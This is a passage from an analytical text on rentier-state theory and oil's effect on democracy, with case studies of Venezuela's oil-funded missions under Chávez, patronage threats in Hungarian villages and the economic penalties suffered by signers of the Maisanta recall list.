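A benefit should also win more votes when people think the opposition would end it, as Svolik's model predicts. In 2014 Fidesz promised to defend the energy cuts at all costs, and Batory judged its rivals' promises too unrealistic to match the cuts. In Poland in 2023, by contrast, Law and Justice promised to raise the child benefit to 800 złoty from the following year, and the main opposition party called for the increase to start sooner. Families could vote against the government without expecting to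 lose the money, and Law and Justice lost its majority that October.

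## Governments that live on resource revenue: the theory of the rentier state

Orbán's government made foreign energy companies pay for its first cuts in household bills because it couldn't afford a large spending increase. A government that sells oil can pay for such benefits without charging anyone at home. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that draws much of its revenue from rents and so needs little tax from its citizens. Rents are the income that owning or controlling something scarce brings in beyond the cost of producing it. According to the theory, citizens of such states make weaker demands for a say in how they are governed.

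### From Iran to a general theory

In the early twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" to describe European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These rents include oil royalties and the fees ships pay to pass through the Suez Canal.

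Little more appeared on the subject until 1987, when Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*. Beblawi added two conditions to Mahdavy's definition: the state must receive the rents directly, and only a few people can help generate them, while most people only distribute or spend them. Luciani contrasted states that allocate money from abroad with states that depend on domestic production, and linked low taxes to weak demands for representation.

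Beblawi's conditions exclude most farm exporters. Coffee or cotton yields little rent, the income goes mainly to private growers and traders, and the work employs many people. But a copper mine could qualify as easily as an oil field, and some people use the same reasoning to compare future revenue from AI to oil.

### How oil money could keep people quiet

Ross separates several explanations that earlier case studies often treated as one. He calls the three that concern taxes, spending and independent organizations the "rentier effect".

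The argument about taxes comes from the history of England and France, where demands for representation grew as monarchs tried to raise more tax. A ruler with oil revenue doesn't have to ask people for taxes. In Kuwait and Qatar, for example, the discovery of oil made the governments less accountable to the merchant class. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad seems to have increased pressure for representation in the 1980s. But Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxation had ever produced such demands in the Middle East. Heavy taxes there had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but not demands for democracy.

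Authoritarian governments generally try to win people over with public money, but oil gives some of them far more to spend and fewer limits on spending it. Scholars have argued that the governments of Saudi Arabia and Libya used oil money to reduce pressure for democracy, and that Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped prop up one-party rule.

Oil money may also prevent people from organizing independently of the state. Business owners and civic associations that depend on government money are less likely to demand political rights. Scholars disagree about whether rulers intend this. Kiren Chaudhry argues that Middle Eastern governments in the 1970s deliberately destroyed independent institutions and set up their own. Ruth First saw no consistent policy against an independent business class in Libya, though state enterprises held back its growth.

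Ross treats repression as a separate effect. Citizens of an oil state may want democracy as much as anyone else, but their government can afford more soldiers and police. Iran spent much of its oil wealth on the military before the 1979 revolution, and the Republic of Congo used its oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

His last explanation, the "modernization effect", is that a country can get rich from oil without the social changes that economic development usually brings. Those changes include more education and more specialized jobs, which may make people better able to organize and bargain with those in power. This explanation doesn't depend on what the government does with the money.

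These mechanisms can operate together, but people acquiesce for a different reason under each. Low taxes give people less reason to pay attention to the government, spending makes them satisfied or dependent, and repression makes them afraid. Evidence that oil keeps autocrats in office therefore doesn't prove that oil money bought the public's consent.

### Ross's test

Most earlier studies looked at oil states in the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian whether it had oil or not. To find out whether oil made a difference, Ross needed countries that varied more. He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 to estimate this equation:

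$$\text{Regime}_{i,t} = a + b_1\text{Oil}_{i,t-5} + b_2\text{Minerals}_{i,t-5} + b_3\ln(\text{Income}_{i,t-5}) + b_4\text{Islam}_i + b_5\text{OECD}_i + b_6\text{Regime}_{i,t-5} + \text{Year}_t$$

Here $i$ is the country and $t$ is the year. Regime is the country's score on the Polity index, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic. Oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and Minerals is the same for other minerals. The equation compares countries in the same year that have similar incomes, Muslim shares of the population and Polity scores five years earlier, and it adjusts for membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Because it includes the earlier score, it measures whether countries with more oil moved further away from democracy, or less far towards it, over those five years.

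Ross estimates that each percentage point of GDP from fuel exports lowers a country's democracy score by about 0.035. For countries like Angola, Nigeria and Kuwait, where these exports were around 45 percent of GDP in the mid-1990s, that implies a loss of roughly 1.5 points. As rentier theory predicts, other minerals have a similar effect, but food and other farm exports don't.

New oil also raises incomes, which favours democracy and offsets some of the damage. Suppose a country of 20 million people finds a field that earns $10 billion a year, or $500 per person. Ross's model predicts a net loss of 0.93 points over five years if income per person was $800 beforehand, but only 0.16 if it was $8,000. This is mainly because the new oil would make up more than a third of the poorer country's economy but only about 6 percent of the richer one's.

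The estimates depend heavily on a few countries. When Ross allowed for anything else that might make the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula less democratic, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. Those states are so rich in oil that it is hard to separate the influence of oil from that of their monarchies or history.

### Which mechanism the figures support

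Ross also tried to find out how oil had this effect. If it works by lowering taxes, for instance, then adding a measure of taxation to the equation should account for part of what had looked like the effect of oil. He compared the estimates with and without each such measure:

| Mechanism | What Ross measured | Change in the estimated effect of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Low taxes | Share of government revenue from personal and corporate taxes | 17% smaller |
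| Spending | Government consumption as a share of GDP | 7% smaller |
| Fewer independent groups | Size of government relative to the economy | None |
| Repression | Military spending as a share of national income | 6% smaller |

Each measure was linked to democracy in the expected direction, although the link with military spending was only marginally significant. None explains much of oil's effect. The percentages can't be added together, because each test was missing data for different countries.

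The result for taxes is the largest, but it only appeared when Ross measured taxes one year before the Polity score, and it quickly faded with a gap of two or three years. He concludes that people respond to a tax increase right away or not at all, which fits poorly with a theory meant to explain decades of political quiet. The link between government consumption and less democracy was about as strong after three years as after one. However, government consumption covers public salaries and purchases, so it would include the jobs a government hands out but not the money it sends to households.

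National figures also can't show whether people watch a clinic's budget more closely when their taxes pay for it than when oil revenue does. Experiments can test this by changing where people believe the money comes from, as Laura Paler did in Indonesia and Lucy Martin did in Uganda. Even if taxpayers do watch more closely, they still have to turn their attention into pressure that a ruler can't ignore.

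### Comparing countries with their own past

A country with oil may be authoritarian for reasons that have nothing to do with oil, such as its colonial history, and no list of control variables can cover them all. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that this problem undermined most of the evidence. They instead followed countries over a much longer period to see whether each became less democratic as its resource wealth grew.

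The statistical technique, called country fixed effects, gives every country its own baseline and compares only changes within each country. This controls for everything about a country that stays the same. The gap between Saudi Arabia's low average score and Norway's high one therefore no longer counts as evidence about the effect of oil. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his 2001 article, that oil was no longer statistically significant when he used fixed effects.

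Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to look separately at 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Resource wealth seemed to go with less democracy in only eight of them. It went with more democracy in 19, and there was no clear pattern in 26. When they pooled 163 countries and allowed for each one's baseline, more oil income went with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected to both parts of their argument. Looking at oil states on their own can't show what would have happened to them without oil. Many of them did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised further and faster. Haber and Menaldo had counted the oil states' slower progress as evidence that oil did no harm.

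They object that the pooled analysis assumes oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars), and in 1949 only four did. Even then, the governments of poorer countries received little of the money, because a few large foreign companies, nicknamed the "Seven Sisters", controlled production and sales and kept most of the rents. If oil strengthens a ruler by giving him money to spend, it could hardly have done so under this arrangement.

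This changed in the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized foreign companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Bernard Mommer, whom Andersen and Ross cite, estimates that governments received half of the profits from oil in the early 1960s and, because of the expropriations, 98 percent in 1974. The yearly chance of a country becoming democratic then diverged sharply:

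| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 | Less than $500 | More than $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.26% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 3.51% | 0.74% |

A country with a 3.70 percent chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 56 percent chance of doing so within 22 years. At 1.56 percent a year, the chance is about 29 percent.

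The table compares oil countries with other countries, so it is open to Haber and Menaldo's original criticism. But Andersen and Ross also found the break when they gave each country its own baseline, as Haber and Menaldo had. In one version of the model, moving the break by four years makes a large difference. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by about 1 point out of 100 over five years if the break comes in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it comes in 1984. Andersen and Ross suggest that governments took control of their oil gradually and at different times, so no single date fits every country.

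The evidence for the break is stronger than the evidence for their explanation of it. They say they can't prove nationalization was the cause, because the data on it aren't reliable enough. Nationalization gave rulers a larger share of oil revenue, but oil prices also soared in the 1970s, and either change would have given them more to spend.

### What the studies say together

Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies in a meta-analysis. He found a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide that was too large to dismiss, but it varied considerably between regions and between countries with different institutions. The results offer some support for the modernization effect, since oil may have held democracy back indirectly by harming education, though it didn't seem to do so by slowing the growth of incomes or cities.

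A meta-analysis can't remove a flaw shared by most of the studies it combines. Authoritarian governments are more likely to have gaps in their statistics, and researchers usually leave out a country in any year for which a figure is missing. This leaves samples with too many democracies, which could hide some of the effect of oil on autocracies.

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) says there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This claim is narrower than the one in his 2001 article, that oil and other minerals make states less democratic, because it covers only petroleum and only governments that are already authoritarian.

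### Norway and Latin America

Norway is the best-known exception. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth over 13 percent of GDP, more than Iran's had been in 1983, yet it remained a democracy. The usual explanation is that Norway was democratic before it found oil, so elected politicians had to account to existing institutions for the new revenue. Ross's model suggests instead that oil does little political damage in a country that is already rich. Norway was both rich and democratic, so its experience can't show which mattered more.

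Ahmadov's results cast some doubt on the usual explanation. Whether oil harmed democracy seemed to depend less on a country's previous type of government than on its wider economic and political institutions. A country that had held elections for years could therefore still be vulnerable if its courts and auditors were weak.

Latin America is harder for the theory to explain. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning has shown that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratize if they had oil.

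Dunning argues that oil can make democracy more stable by reducing conflict over redistribution. In a very unequal country, the rich may fear that a poor majority will vote to tax them heavily, and may support a coup to prevent it. If oil pays for schools and pensions, the majority has less need to tax the rich, and the rich have less to fear from elections. Oil money still buys acquiescence, but it does so from wealthy people who might otherwise have helped overthrow an elected government.

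Oil might make the rich less likely to back a coup, but this gives democracy less protection against elected leaders who dismantle checks on their power, such as the courts and legislature. In the model by Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik, oil revenue makes poor voters more willing to remove such checks. Both effects could occur in the same country.

### What follows for elected governments

Rentier theory was first developed to explain why kings and dictators stayed in power, and the evidence for it is strongest in those regimes. Andersen and Ross note that other studies find no average effect of oil on countries that are already democratic. Desai and colleagues' study of authoritarian bargains suggested a similar pattern.

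Many of the cross-national studies aren't well suited to detecting executive aggrandizement. Ross's equation treats a dictatorship that fails to liberalize much like a democracy that declines, since both score lower than the model would otherwise predict. A study of transitions to democracy leaves out the decline of existing democracies. And an average effect of zero could mean that oil affects no democracy, or that it stabilizes some and undermines others.

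The mechanisms also work differently under an elected leader. The argument about taxes draws on European history, in which taxpayers wanted a parliament they didn't yet have, whereas citizens of a democracy have to decide whether to defend the one they have. Low taxes might make them less willing to defend it, but only if they value it mainly as a way to control how the government spends their money. Someone who relies on a court to protect her from the police has reason to defend that court even if she pays no tax.

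Spending is more directly useful to a leader who has to win elections. Oil revenue also lets him spend generously without openly taking money from another group of voters, at least while prices are high. But if voters expect his opponents to spend the oil money just as freely, his spending won't buy him the tolerance that Svolik's model describes.

Oil can also weaken checks on the executive without changing voters' opinions. Andersen and Ross report that many rulers used national oil companies to control patronage and keep the transactions secret. Money spent this way is hard for a legislature to block or an auditor to trace, so an elected president who controls such a company gains some freedom from oversight.

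Oil is not necessary for executive aggrandizement, since Erdoğan and Orbán both expanded their power without living on resource revenue. An oil boom also doesn't prove that the money kept a leader in office. Putin's early popularity followed the start of the war in Chechnya, which suggests that a leader's support during a boom may have other causes. To test whether oil money buys votes for an elected leader, researchers need evidence on who received it and how they voted, and they have looked for this in Venezuela under Chávez.

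## Oil-funded social programmes: Venezuela under Chávez

The programmes that made Chávez known as a champion of the poor, which he called missions, began in 2003, more than four years after he took office. There were at least 15, and they taught adults to read, retrained unemployed workers, put Cuban doctors in poor neighbourhoods and sold food below the market price. Rodríguez (2008) writes in *Wounded Tiger* that before 2003 the government mostly continued its predecessor's anti-poverty programmes, through an agency that was chronically short of money. Francisco Rodríguez had been chief economist of Venezuela's National Assembly and became a prominent critic of the missions.

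The missions came too late to explain why voters approved Chávez's new constitution in 1999. Kronick, Plunkett and Rodriguez (2022) find in *Backsliding by Surprise* that he first won power with support from all classes and across the traditional political spectrum, after a campaign that emphasized his plan to remake political institutions. Many Venezuelans therefore backed that plan before he had given them any benefits.

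### Spending oil money outside the budget

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, used to pass its earnings to the government as taxes, royalties and dividends, and the Assembly had to approve how the government spent them. In December 2002 the opposition began a two-month national strike that paralysed the oil industry. After the strike failed, Chávez fired thousands of opposition supporters from the industry and took control of PDVSA. According to *Magna Carta and the Subtle Art of Chavista Budgeting* (2004), a post on the opposition blog Caracas Chronicles, PDVSA then sold the oil and spent the earnings itself on the president's instructions, so the Assembly had no chance to question the spending.

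A US embassy cable from June 2004, published by Scoop, called PDVSA the main agent for carrying out Chávez's social programmes. The company had budgeted over $1.7 billion for them that year. *An Empty Research Agenda* (Weisbrot 2008), a defence of the government's record, puts PDVSA's social spending in 2006 at $13.3 billion, or 7.3 percent of GDP. The central government spent another 13.6 percent of GDP on social programmes, so about a third of the total bypassed the ordinary budget.

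A second channel was Fonden, a development fund that began with a law the Assembly itself passed in 2005. Euromoney reported that the law required the transfer of "excess" foreign reserves to the fund. Caracas Chronicles' *Into Fonden's Heart of Darkness* (2012) quotes a Reuters investigation which found that Fonden had taken in close to $100 billion of oil revenue in seven years and accounted for half of all public investment. The government gave no official account of Fonden's yearly spending until 2011, when an opposition legislator, Carlos Ramos, asked the finance minister for one. The account showed that Fonden had spent $9.6 billion in 2010. Caracas Chronicles' *9,621,334,845.49 vs. 314* (2011) points out that Article 314 of Chávez's own constitution forbids spending that the Assembly has not approved. Ramos also found that the listed projects added up to about $29 billion less than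 the total the minister had given. Legislators had no good way to find out where that money was, though the gap doesn't prove that anyone stole it.

Unlike Orbán's housing grants, which were independent of his changes to the courts, Venezuela's social benefits were paid for in a way that removed a check on the executive, the legislature's control over public money. Venezuelans could have had their clinics without giving up that control, because Chávez's allies held a majority in the Assembly and would probably have approved the spending. But he would have had to disclose it and let the opposition debate it.

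### From the recall vote to the end of term limits

The table lists the main political events alongside the price of oil and the official poverty rate. The prices are for Brent crude, a world benchmark. Venezuela's oil is heavier and sold for less.

| Period | Main events | Oil price per barrel | Households in poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | New constitution (December 1999) | $18 in 1999, $24 in 2001 | 43% in early 1999 |
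| 2002–2003 | Failed coup (April 2002), national strike, first missions (2003) | $25 in 2002, $29 in 2003 | 55% in late 2003 |
| 2004–2007 | Chávez wins the recall vote (August 2004), fills an enlarged Supreme Court (December 2004), wins re-election (2006) and loses a vote on a new package of constitutional changes (December 2007) | $38 in 2004, $72 in 2007 | 27.5% in early 2007 |
| 2008–2009 | Voters abolish term limits (February 2009) | $97 in 2008, $43 in February 2009 | 26% in late 2008 |

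After the 2002 coup attempt, only about 30 percent of Venezuelans approved of Chávez. His constitution let voters recall a president halfway through his term, which for Chávez meant after August 2003. He launched the literacy programme, Misión Robinson, on 1 July 2003. The opposition submitted 3.5 million signatures that December, but the electoral council made about a third of the signers confirm their signatures in person, and the vote did not take place until August 2004. By then the missions had been running for a year and oil prices were rising. Chávez won by 59.1 percent to 40.6, and international observers endorsed the result.

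Many accounts credit the missions with this victory. Rodríguez thinks they helped, but points out that the opposition's strike had cost the country more than 10 percent of GDP. Chávez could blame the strike for a recession that had begun before it, and then take credit for the recovery. New programmes started, jobs returned and the opposition lost credibility all within about a year, and a single national result can't show how much each mattered.

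In May 2004, three months before Chávez won the recall referendum, his allies in the Assembly passed the law that let him pack the Supreme Court. It raised the number of judges from 20 to 32, and his allies filled the new seats that December. Venezuelans never voted on the law. The missions may have helped by keeping Chávez in office while his allies chose the judges, but that doesn't mean the recipients accepted a weaker court in return.

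### What voters refused in 2007

In December 2006, voters re-elected Chávez with about 63 percent of the vote. A year later he asked them to abolish presidential term limits, give the executive much more power and clear the way for a socialist economy. The package also offered direct benefits, such as a shorter working day and social security for informal workers. It lost by about 51 percent to 49. About 7.3 million people had voted for Chávez in 2006, but only 4.4 million voted for his changes. The "no" side got only slightly more votes than his main opponent had in 2006, so most of the supporters he lost probably stayed at home.

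In a presidential election, people have to choose a leader and his methods together, but this referendum let them vote on Chávez's powers without voting on Chávez himself. He would remain president for another five years and could keep funding the missions whatever the result. Voters therefore put few benefits at risk by refusing him the new powers, unlike voters in Svolik's model. Chávez had won his election by a landslide, but nearly 3 million fewer people voted for the new powers than had voted for him, and the proposal was defeated.

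Another possible explanation for the defeat is the economy. Poverty was far lower than in 2003, but price controls had made staples such as milk and black beans hard to find. Rodríguez (2007) suggests in slides from that month, *Sharing the Oil Wealth?*, that economic trouble may have played an important part. The government's closure of the television station RCTV had also angered people. If the shortages were decisive, the defeat is what we would expect if voters were accepting new presidential powers in return for economic benefits, since the president had stopped keeping his side of the bargain. National vote totals can't separate voters who objected to the new powers from those who were tired of the shortages.

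Fourteen months later, Chávez held a second referendum, and about 55 percent of voters approved the abolition of term limits. Oil had by then fallen to less than a third of its peak the previous summer, though households may not have felt this yet. Chávez thus lost when oil prices were high and won after they collapsed, which is hard to explain if consent rose and fell with oil money. He had the advantage of a second attempt, and the question was much narrower than in 2007. It also covered governors, mayors and legislators as well as the president, which gave other politicians a reason to campaign for it.

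### Whether the money followed poverty or politics

In *Clientelism and Social Funds*, Penfold-Becerra (2007) uses data on how the government distributed money for some of the missions around the country. He finds that the government both distributed oil income to the very poor and used the funds for clientelism. He attributes the clientelism to growing electoral competition and weak institutional constraints.

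The two findings are compatible. A government that can't reach every poor neighbourhood at once has to choose among them, and it can favour those where it most needs votes. Spending the money through PDVSA probably made such targeting easier, because an Assembly that controlled the budget might have insisted on published criteria. But data on where the money went can't show whether officials made a person's place in a programme depend on her vote.

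### A literacy campaign without much literacy

In October 2005 Chávez declared Venezuela free of illiteracy. The government said that Misión Robinson had taught almost 1.5 million adults to read and write in just over two years, but the 2001 census had counted only 1.08 million illiterate people over 15.

Ortega and Rodríguez (2008), in *Freed from Illiteracy?*, checked the government's literacy claim against its own household surveys. Literacy had been rising for decades as younger, more literate generations replaced older ones, so they compared each age group with its earlier trend. They also compared changes in literacy across states. They found at most a small positive effect, and in many versions of the analysis could not distinguish it from zero. Based on the surveys, Venezuela had an estimated 1.11 million illiterate people in early 2003 and still had 1.01 million in late 2005. In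 the most favourable estimate in Rodríguez's slides, the mission taught about 51,000 people to read, roughly one for every 29 the government claimed.

Rosnick and Weisbrot (2008), of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) in Washington, replied that the surveys were too crude for this purpose. Interviewers asked whoever was at home whether each member of the family could read and write, so a man who could sign his name might count as literate both before and after the course, however much he had learned. They also argued that the statistical tests could not rule out a large programme. The objection about the surveys is fair, and it weakens the conclusion that the mission achieved almost nothing. But it does not support the claim that illiteracy had ended, since relatives still described about a million people as unable to read. Weisbrot himself accepts that the government may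 have exaggerated.

Such a programme could still have won support in several ways. Rodríguez argues that the missions' high ratings in their first months reflected approval of a new effort against poverty, since it was too early to judge the results. Hungary's rural housing grants seem to have won early support in a similar way. About 93 percent of Venezuelan adults could already read, so most voters learned about the literacy campaign from the news. They saw victory declared on television, where someone read out congratulations from the head of UNESCO, the United Nations education agency. They may have taken the campaign as a sign of whose side the government was on, much as Manacorda and colleagues think poor Uruguayans interpreted their cash payments.

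Other missions gave people benefits they could see for themselves, so they had no particular reason to care whether the literacy figures were right. According to Weisbrot, the number of primary care doctors in the public sector rose from 1,628 in 1998 to 19,571 by early 2007, and about 40 percent of the population gained access to subsidized food.

The false claim that illiteracy had ended harmed people who still wanted to learn to read. Rodríguez tells of Diego Soto, a government supporter who in early 2006 found 13 neighbours who could not read and tried to organize a class for them. He visited six government offices to ask for the teaching materials, but none would help because illiteracy had officially ended.

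### Which classes voted for Chávez

If poor Venezuelans had voted for Chávez in return for the missions, his oil-funded social programmes, they should have become more likely than others to vote for him. Lupu (2010), in *Who Votes for Chavismo?*, tested this with surveys of four votes between 1998 and 2006. He divided respondents into four income groups and adjusted for age, sex, education and region. He did not adjust for opinions about the economy, because being poor might have shaped them.

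| Vote | Who was more or less likely to support Chávez |
|---|---|
| 1998 election | Support fell steadily as income rose, but only among people who voted |
| 2000 election | No steady pattern, though some of the richest were less likely |
| 2004 recall | No clear difference between income groups |
| 2006 election | The middle groups were more likely than either the poorest or the richest |

Chávez therefore depended most on poor voters in 1998, before he had any benefits to hand out. His support then seems to have grown most among the middle class. Lupu also finds no sign that he brought poor people to the polls in greater numbers than others. Middle-class voters may have supported him in 2006 because he promised to nationalize utilities, which might have lowered their bills.

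The recall result is weak evidence about the missions, because the interviews took place in August and September 2003, when the programmes had barely started. Only the 2006 result, from interviews in 2007, comes after they were well established. It counts against the idea that poor people's support was especially easy to buy, but Lupu compared income groups, not people who used the missions with people who didn't. Crime in the slums may have driven poor voters away from Chávez while the missions kept some of them on his side, and the figures can't separate the two effects. Fear of reprisals could also have distorted people's answers, though a polling firm that let some respondents vote on an unmarked slip in 2006 got much the same results as in face-to-face interviews.

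*Class voting or economic voting?*, which covers elections from 1998 to 2015, also finds no consistent split between poor supporters and rich opponents, and concludes that voters mainly responded to the economy. *Explaining the Rise of Class Politics in Venezuela* argues that class did become politically important, but largely because political leaders reshaped people's identities.

### Reward or purchase

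Chávez's defenders thought his popularity was legitimate. In their view, Venezuela had earned enormous sums from oil while many of its citizens went without a doctor, and his government had finally spent some of the money on them. Weisbrot calculates that social spending per person, including PDVSA's, rose by 314 percent after inflation between 1998 and 2006. CEPR argued in 2009 that the economic and social gains made it easy to see why he kept winning. On this view, poor Venezuelans voted for him for the same reason that other voters reward a government for a new hospital or a tax cut.

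Daguerre describes a "social pact" in which Venezuelan governments before Chávez distributed oil revenue to the majority in exchange for political support, until austerity undermined it in the 1980s and 1990s. Those governments faced competitive elections and handed over power when they lost, so a country can have this kind of exchange without losing its checks on the executive.

Rodríguez accepts that poverty fell, but argues that it fell less than it should have, given such rapid growth, and that social spending did not rise as a share of the budget. Weisbrot replies that a family benefits from the amount spent on it, whatever the share, which seems right as far as voters' motives are concerned. Even if Rodríguez is correct, voters may have been sincerely rewarding the programmes or selling their votes, because people can do either whether a programme is good or mediocre.

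Checking whether benefits respond to elections when people's needs haven't changed helps to tell reward from purchase. Finding more government supporters among the recipients proves little, since supporters may be keener to sign up. Rodríguez (2023), in *How Clientelism Works*, avoids this problem by studying an unexpected rerun of the election for governor in the state of Barinas in 2022, under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Voters there became more likely than a comparison group to receive government food packages. Barinas had not suddenly become hungrier than other places, so the election is the likelier reason. But Venezuela was by then much poorer and more repressive than under Chávez, and officials may have used food differently from how they used the missions in 2004.

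It also matters whether recipients felt free to say no. A great many of Chávez's supporters stayed at home in the 2007 referendum, which suggests that they felt free at least to abstain. The programmes therefore look more like an ordinary political reward than a purchase of acceptance. People who opposed him openly had more to fear, because a pro-government legislator had published the names of those who signed the petitions to recall him.

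## Jobs and benefits that can be taken away: patronage as a threat

An official can use a benefit to pressure someone only if he controls who gets it, the recipient has no comparable source of income, and she believes he will find out if she is disloyal. Officials could identify Chávez's opponents from the published names of people who had signed petitions to recall him.

A simple calculation shows why he needs all three. Suppose a mayor gives a woman a job that pays $w$ a month, her next-best income is $a$, and she puts the chance of losing the job if she votes against his party at $s$. Then

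$$\text{expected monthly loss} = s\,(w - a)$$

A woman whose job depends on the mayor may lose it if she votes against him. If the job pays 100 a month, she could earn 30 elsewhere, and the chance of losing the job is one in ten, she expects to lose 7 a month by defying him. If a nearby factory would pay her 90, she expects to lose only 1. She expects to lose nothing, however poor she is, if she is sure that nobody can find out how she voted, or if the mayor has to hire by published rules that a court would enforce.

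The secret ballot should therefore stop most of these threats, but it doesn't hide whether someone voted, signed a petition or went to a rally. Brokers (the local people who deliver votes to a party) also have ways around it. *Civic Mobilization to Defend Electoral Integrity in Hungary* (Folsz 2026) lists several from Hungary, including making voters photograph their ballots and following voters into the booth on the pretext that the voters can't read.

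### Public-works jobs in Hungarian villages

After 2010, Orbán's government made most social assistance conditional on joining a public-works programme. It also let municipalities attach further conditions to unemployment benefits, largely at the mayor's discretion. People in many poor villages had few other sources of income.

Isabela Mares and Lauren Young measured how often local officials and moneylenders used this kind of dependence in the April 2014 election. The following month, they surveyed 1,860 people in 93 small communities. Few people would admit to a stranger that they had voted under threat, so Mares and Young used list experiments, like those that tested Putin's popularity. They gave every respondent three harmless statements about election day and added a sensitive one for some, for example that they had worried a relative would be dropped from public works if they "voted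 wrong".

Two of the harmless statements almost contradicted each other, because one described people voting at different times of day and the other described them rushing to vote first thing in the morning. The third was rarely true. Most people who heard the short list therefore answered "one", so a frightened person who heard the longer list could answer "two" without revealing that she had counted the sensitive statement.

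The experiments covered four practices: threats to take away public-works places, threats by moneylenders to worsen the terms of a loan, gifts in return for votes, and favours from the mayor's staff. Each affected between 5 and 7 percent of respondents. Mares and Young chose three counties where they expected such practices, so the national figures may well have been lower.

Of the respondents who had voted, 96 percent believed their vote was secret, so it is puzzling that mayors bothered with threats. Mares and Young argue that mayors gave jobs and other benefits mainly to people who already supported their party, then threatened to withdraw those benefits from anyone who didn't turn out. The mayor only has to know that a loyal supporter went to vote, without seeing her ballot.

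The survey results mostly fit this account. People who felt closer to a party were more likely to receive welfare, public work or credit, and more likely to report threats. Those who received at least one of these benefits were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to report pressure over welfare. But these are correlations from a single survey, and some people may have grown close to the party because it had given them a job.

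If the explanation is right, the threats made it harder for Fidesz's own voters to withdraw their support but did little to silence committed opponents. A villager who had voted for the party in 2010 but disliked what it then did to the courts could not safely protest by staying at home. She could still have voted for someone else, but that is a bigger step for a loyal supporter than not voting.

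A later working paper by Balázs Reizer and co-authors, summarized by Corvinus University, finds that the government distributed public-works jobs in line with Fidesz's interests and that the programme won votes for Fidesz nationally and for mayors locally. It attributes the extra votes to the threat of losing public work, based on a comparison of places near a geographical boundary.

### What observers changed in 2026, and what they couldn't

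Shortly before the April 2026 election, a civic group called the DE Action Community released a documentary about vote-buying and intimidation in the countryside. Telex's *Independent documentary accuses Orbán government of mass voter intimidation* (2026) reports that the film included interviews with mayors, police officers and people who had taken part in the schemes. Villagers in the film describe threats to their jobs and benefits, and pressure from child protection services. Folsz cites journalists' estimates that such methods won Fidesz 200,000 to 300,000 votes in earlier elections.

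The group warned brokers that it was watching them, then sent more than 2,400 trained volunteers to about 500 polling stations where it expected the worst abuses. Folsz reports that Fidesz did worse than expected in these places and that sudden jumps in turnout, a sign of brokers bringing in busloads of voters, largely disappeared. Turnout there was also lower, even though national turnout reached a record. Fidesz was losing support across the country, so its poor results at these stations are weak evidence on their own that the observers made a difference. The lower turnout is better evidence, since a general swing against the government would not obviously reduce turnout in those villages while raising it elsewhere.

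Hungary's poorest villages mostly stayed with Fidesz when it lost the election to a new party, Tisza. Messing and Durst (2026), in *The Dependence Paradox*, report that across the country's 3,155 settlements, Fidesz's vote share was higher where a larger proportion of people had at most eight years of schooling. They attribute this partly to state television, often these voters' only source of news, and partly to dependence on mayors and religious organizations, which handed out work, medicine, food and even credit. People feared losing these patrons if the government changed.

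A secret ballot offers no protection against that fear. A woman who expects a new government to remove the mayor who looks after her has a reason to vote for the current government even if nobody ever learns how she voted. She is much like the voter in Svolik's model who would lose too much if the challenger won.

Some poor places did vote for Tisza. Messing and Durst suggest, based on fieldwork in one county, that these were typically places where civic activism had survived, or where local entrepreneurs had enough money and influence not to need the mayor. Either could have weakened the mayor's power over voters, but activists also brought in news from outside, so we can't use these cases to separate the effect of dependence on the mayor from that of television.

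### The Venezuelans who signed

Between late 2002 and the end of 2003, more than 4.7 million Venezuelans signed at least one of three petitions for a vote on removing Chávez. In October 2003 Chávez warned on national television that anyone who signed against him would leave a name, identity number and fingerprint on record. A billboard in Caracas read, "Your Vote is Secret, Your Signature is Not."

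In spring 2004 the list of signers of the third petition became part of Maisanta, a computer program that covered all 12.4 million registered voters. An official could type in a voter's identity number and see whether the voter had signed and whether the voter took part in several government social programmes. After Chávez won the recall vote that August, the program spread through the public sector.

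Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues (2009), in *The Price of Political Opposition*, used Maisanta to find out what happened to the signers. They matched its records to the national household survey by neighbourhood, birth date and sex, which gave them 145,937 people interviewed between 1997 and 2006. Signers were better educated and had earned almost 10 percent more than other people before the petitions, so the researchers measured how the income gap between the two groups changed rather than just comparing incomes after 2004.

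The gap was stable until 2004. In 2005 and 2006, signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent relative to everyone else's, and their employment rate by 1.5 percentage points. Hsieh and colleagues put the fall in employment at 1.3 points in the version they published in 2011. Signers became less likely to work in the public sector, by an amount equal to about a tenth of all public employment, and more likely to have informal jobs, which typically pay less and are less secure.

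Economic changes that happened to hurt the kinds of people who opposed Chávez are unlikely to explain the signers' losses. Non-signers who had as much schooling as the signers, or who worked in the same occupations and sectors, suffered no clear loss. Maisanta listed only the signers of the third petition, whose earnings fell by about 9 percent, while people who had signed only the earlier petitions had no measurable loss.

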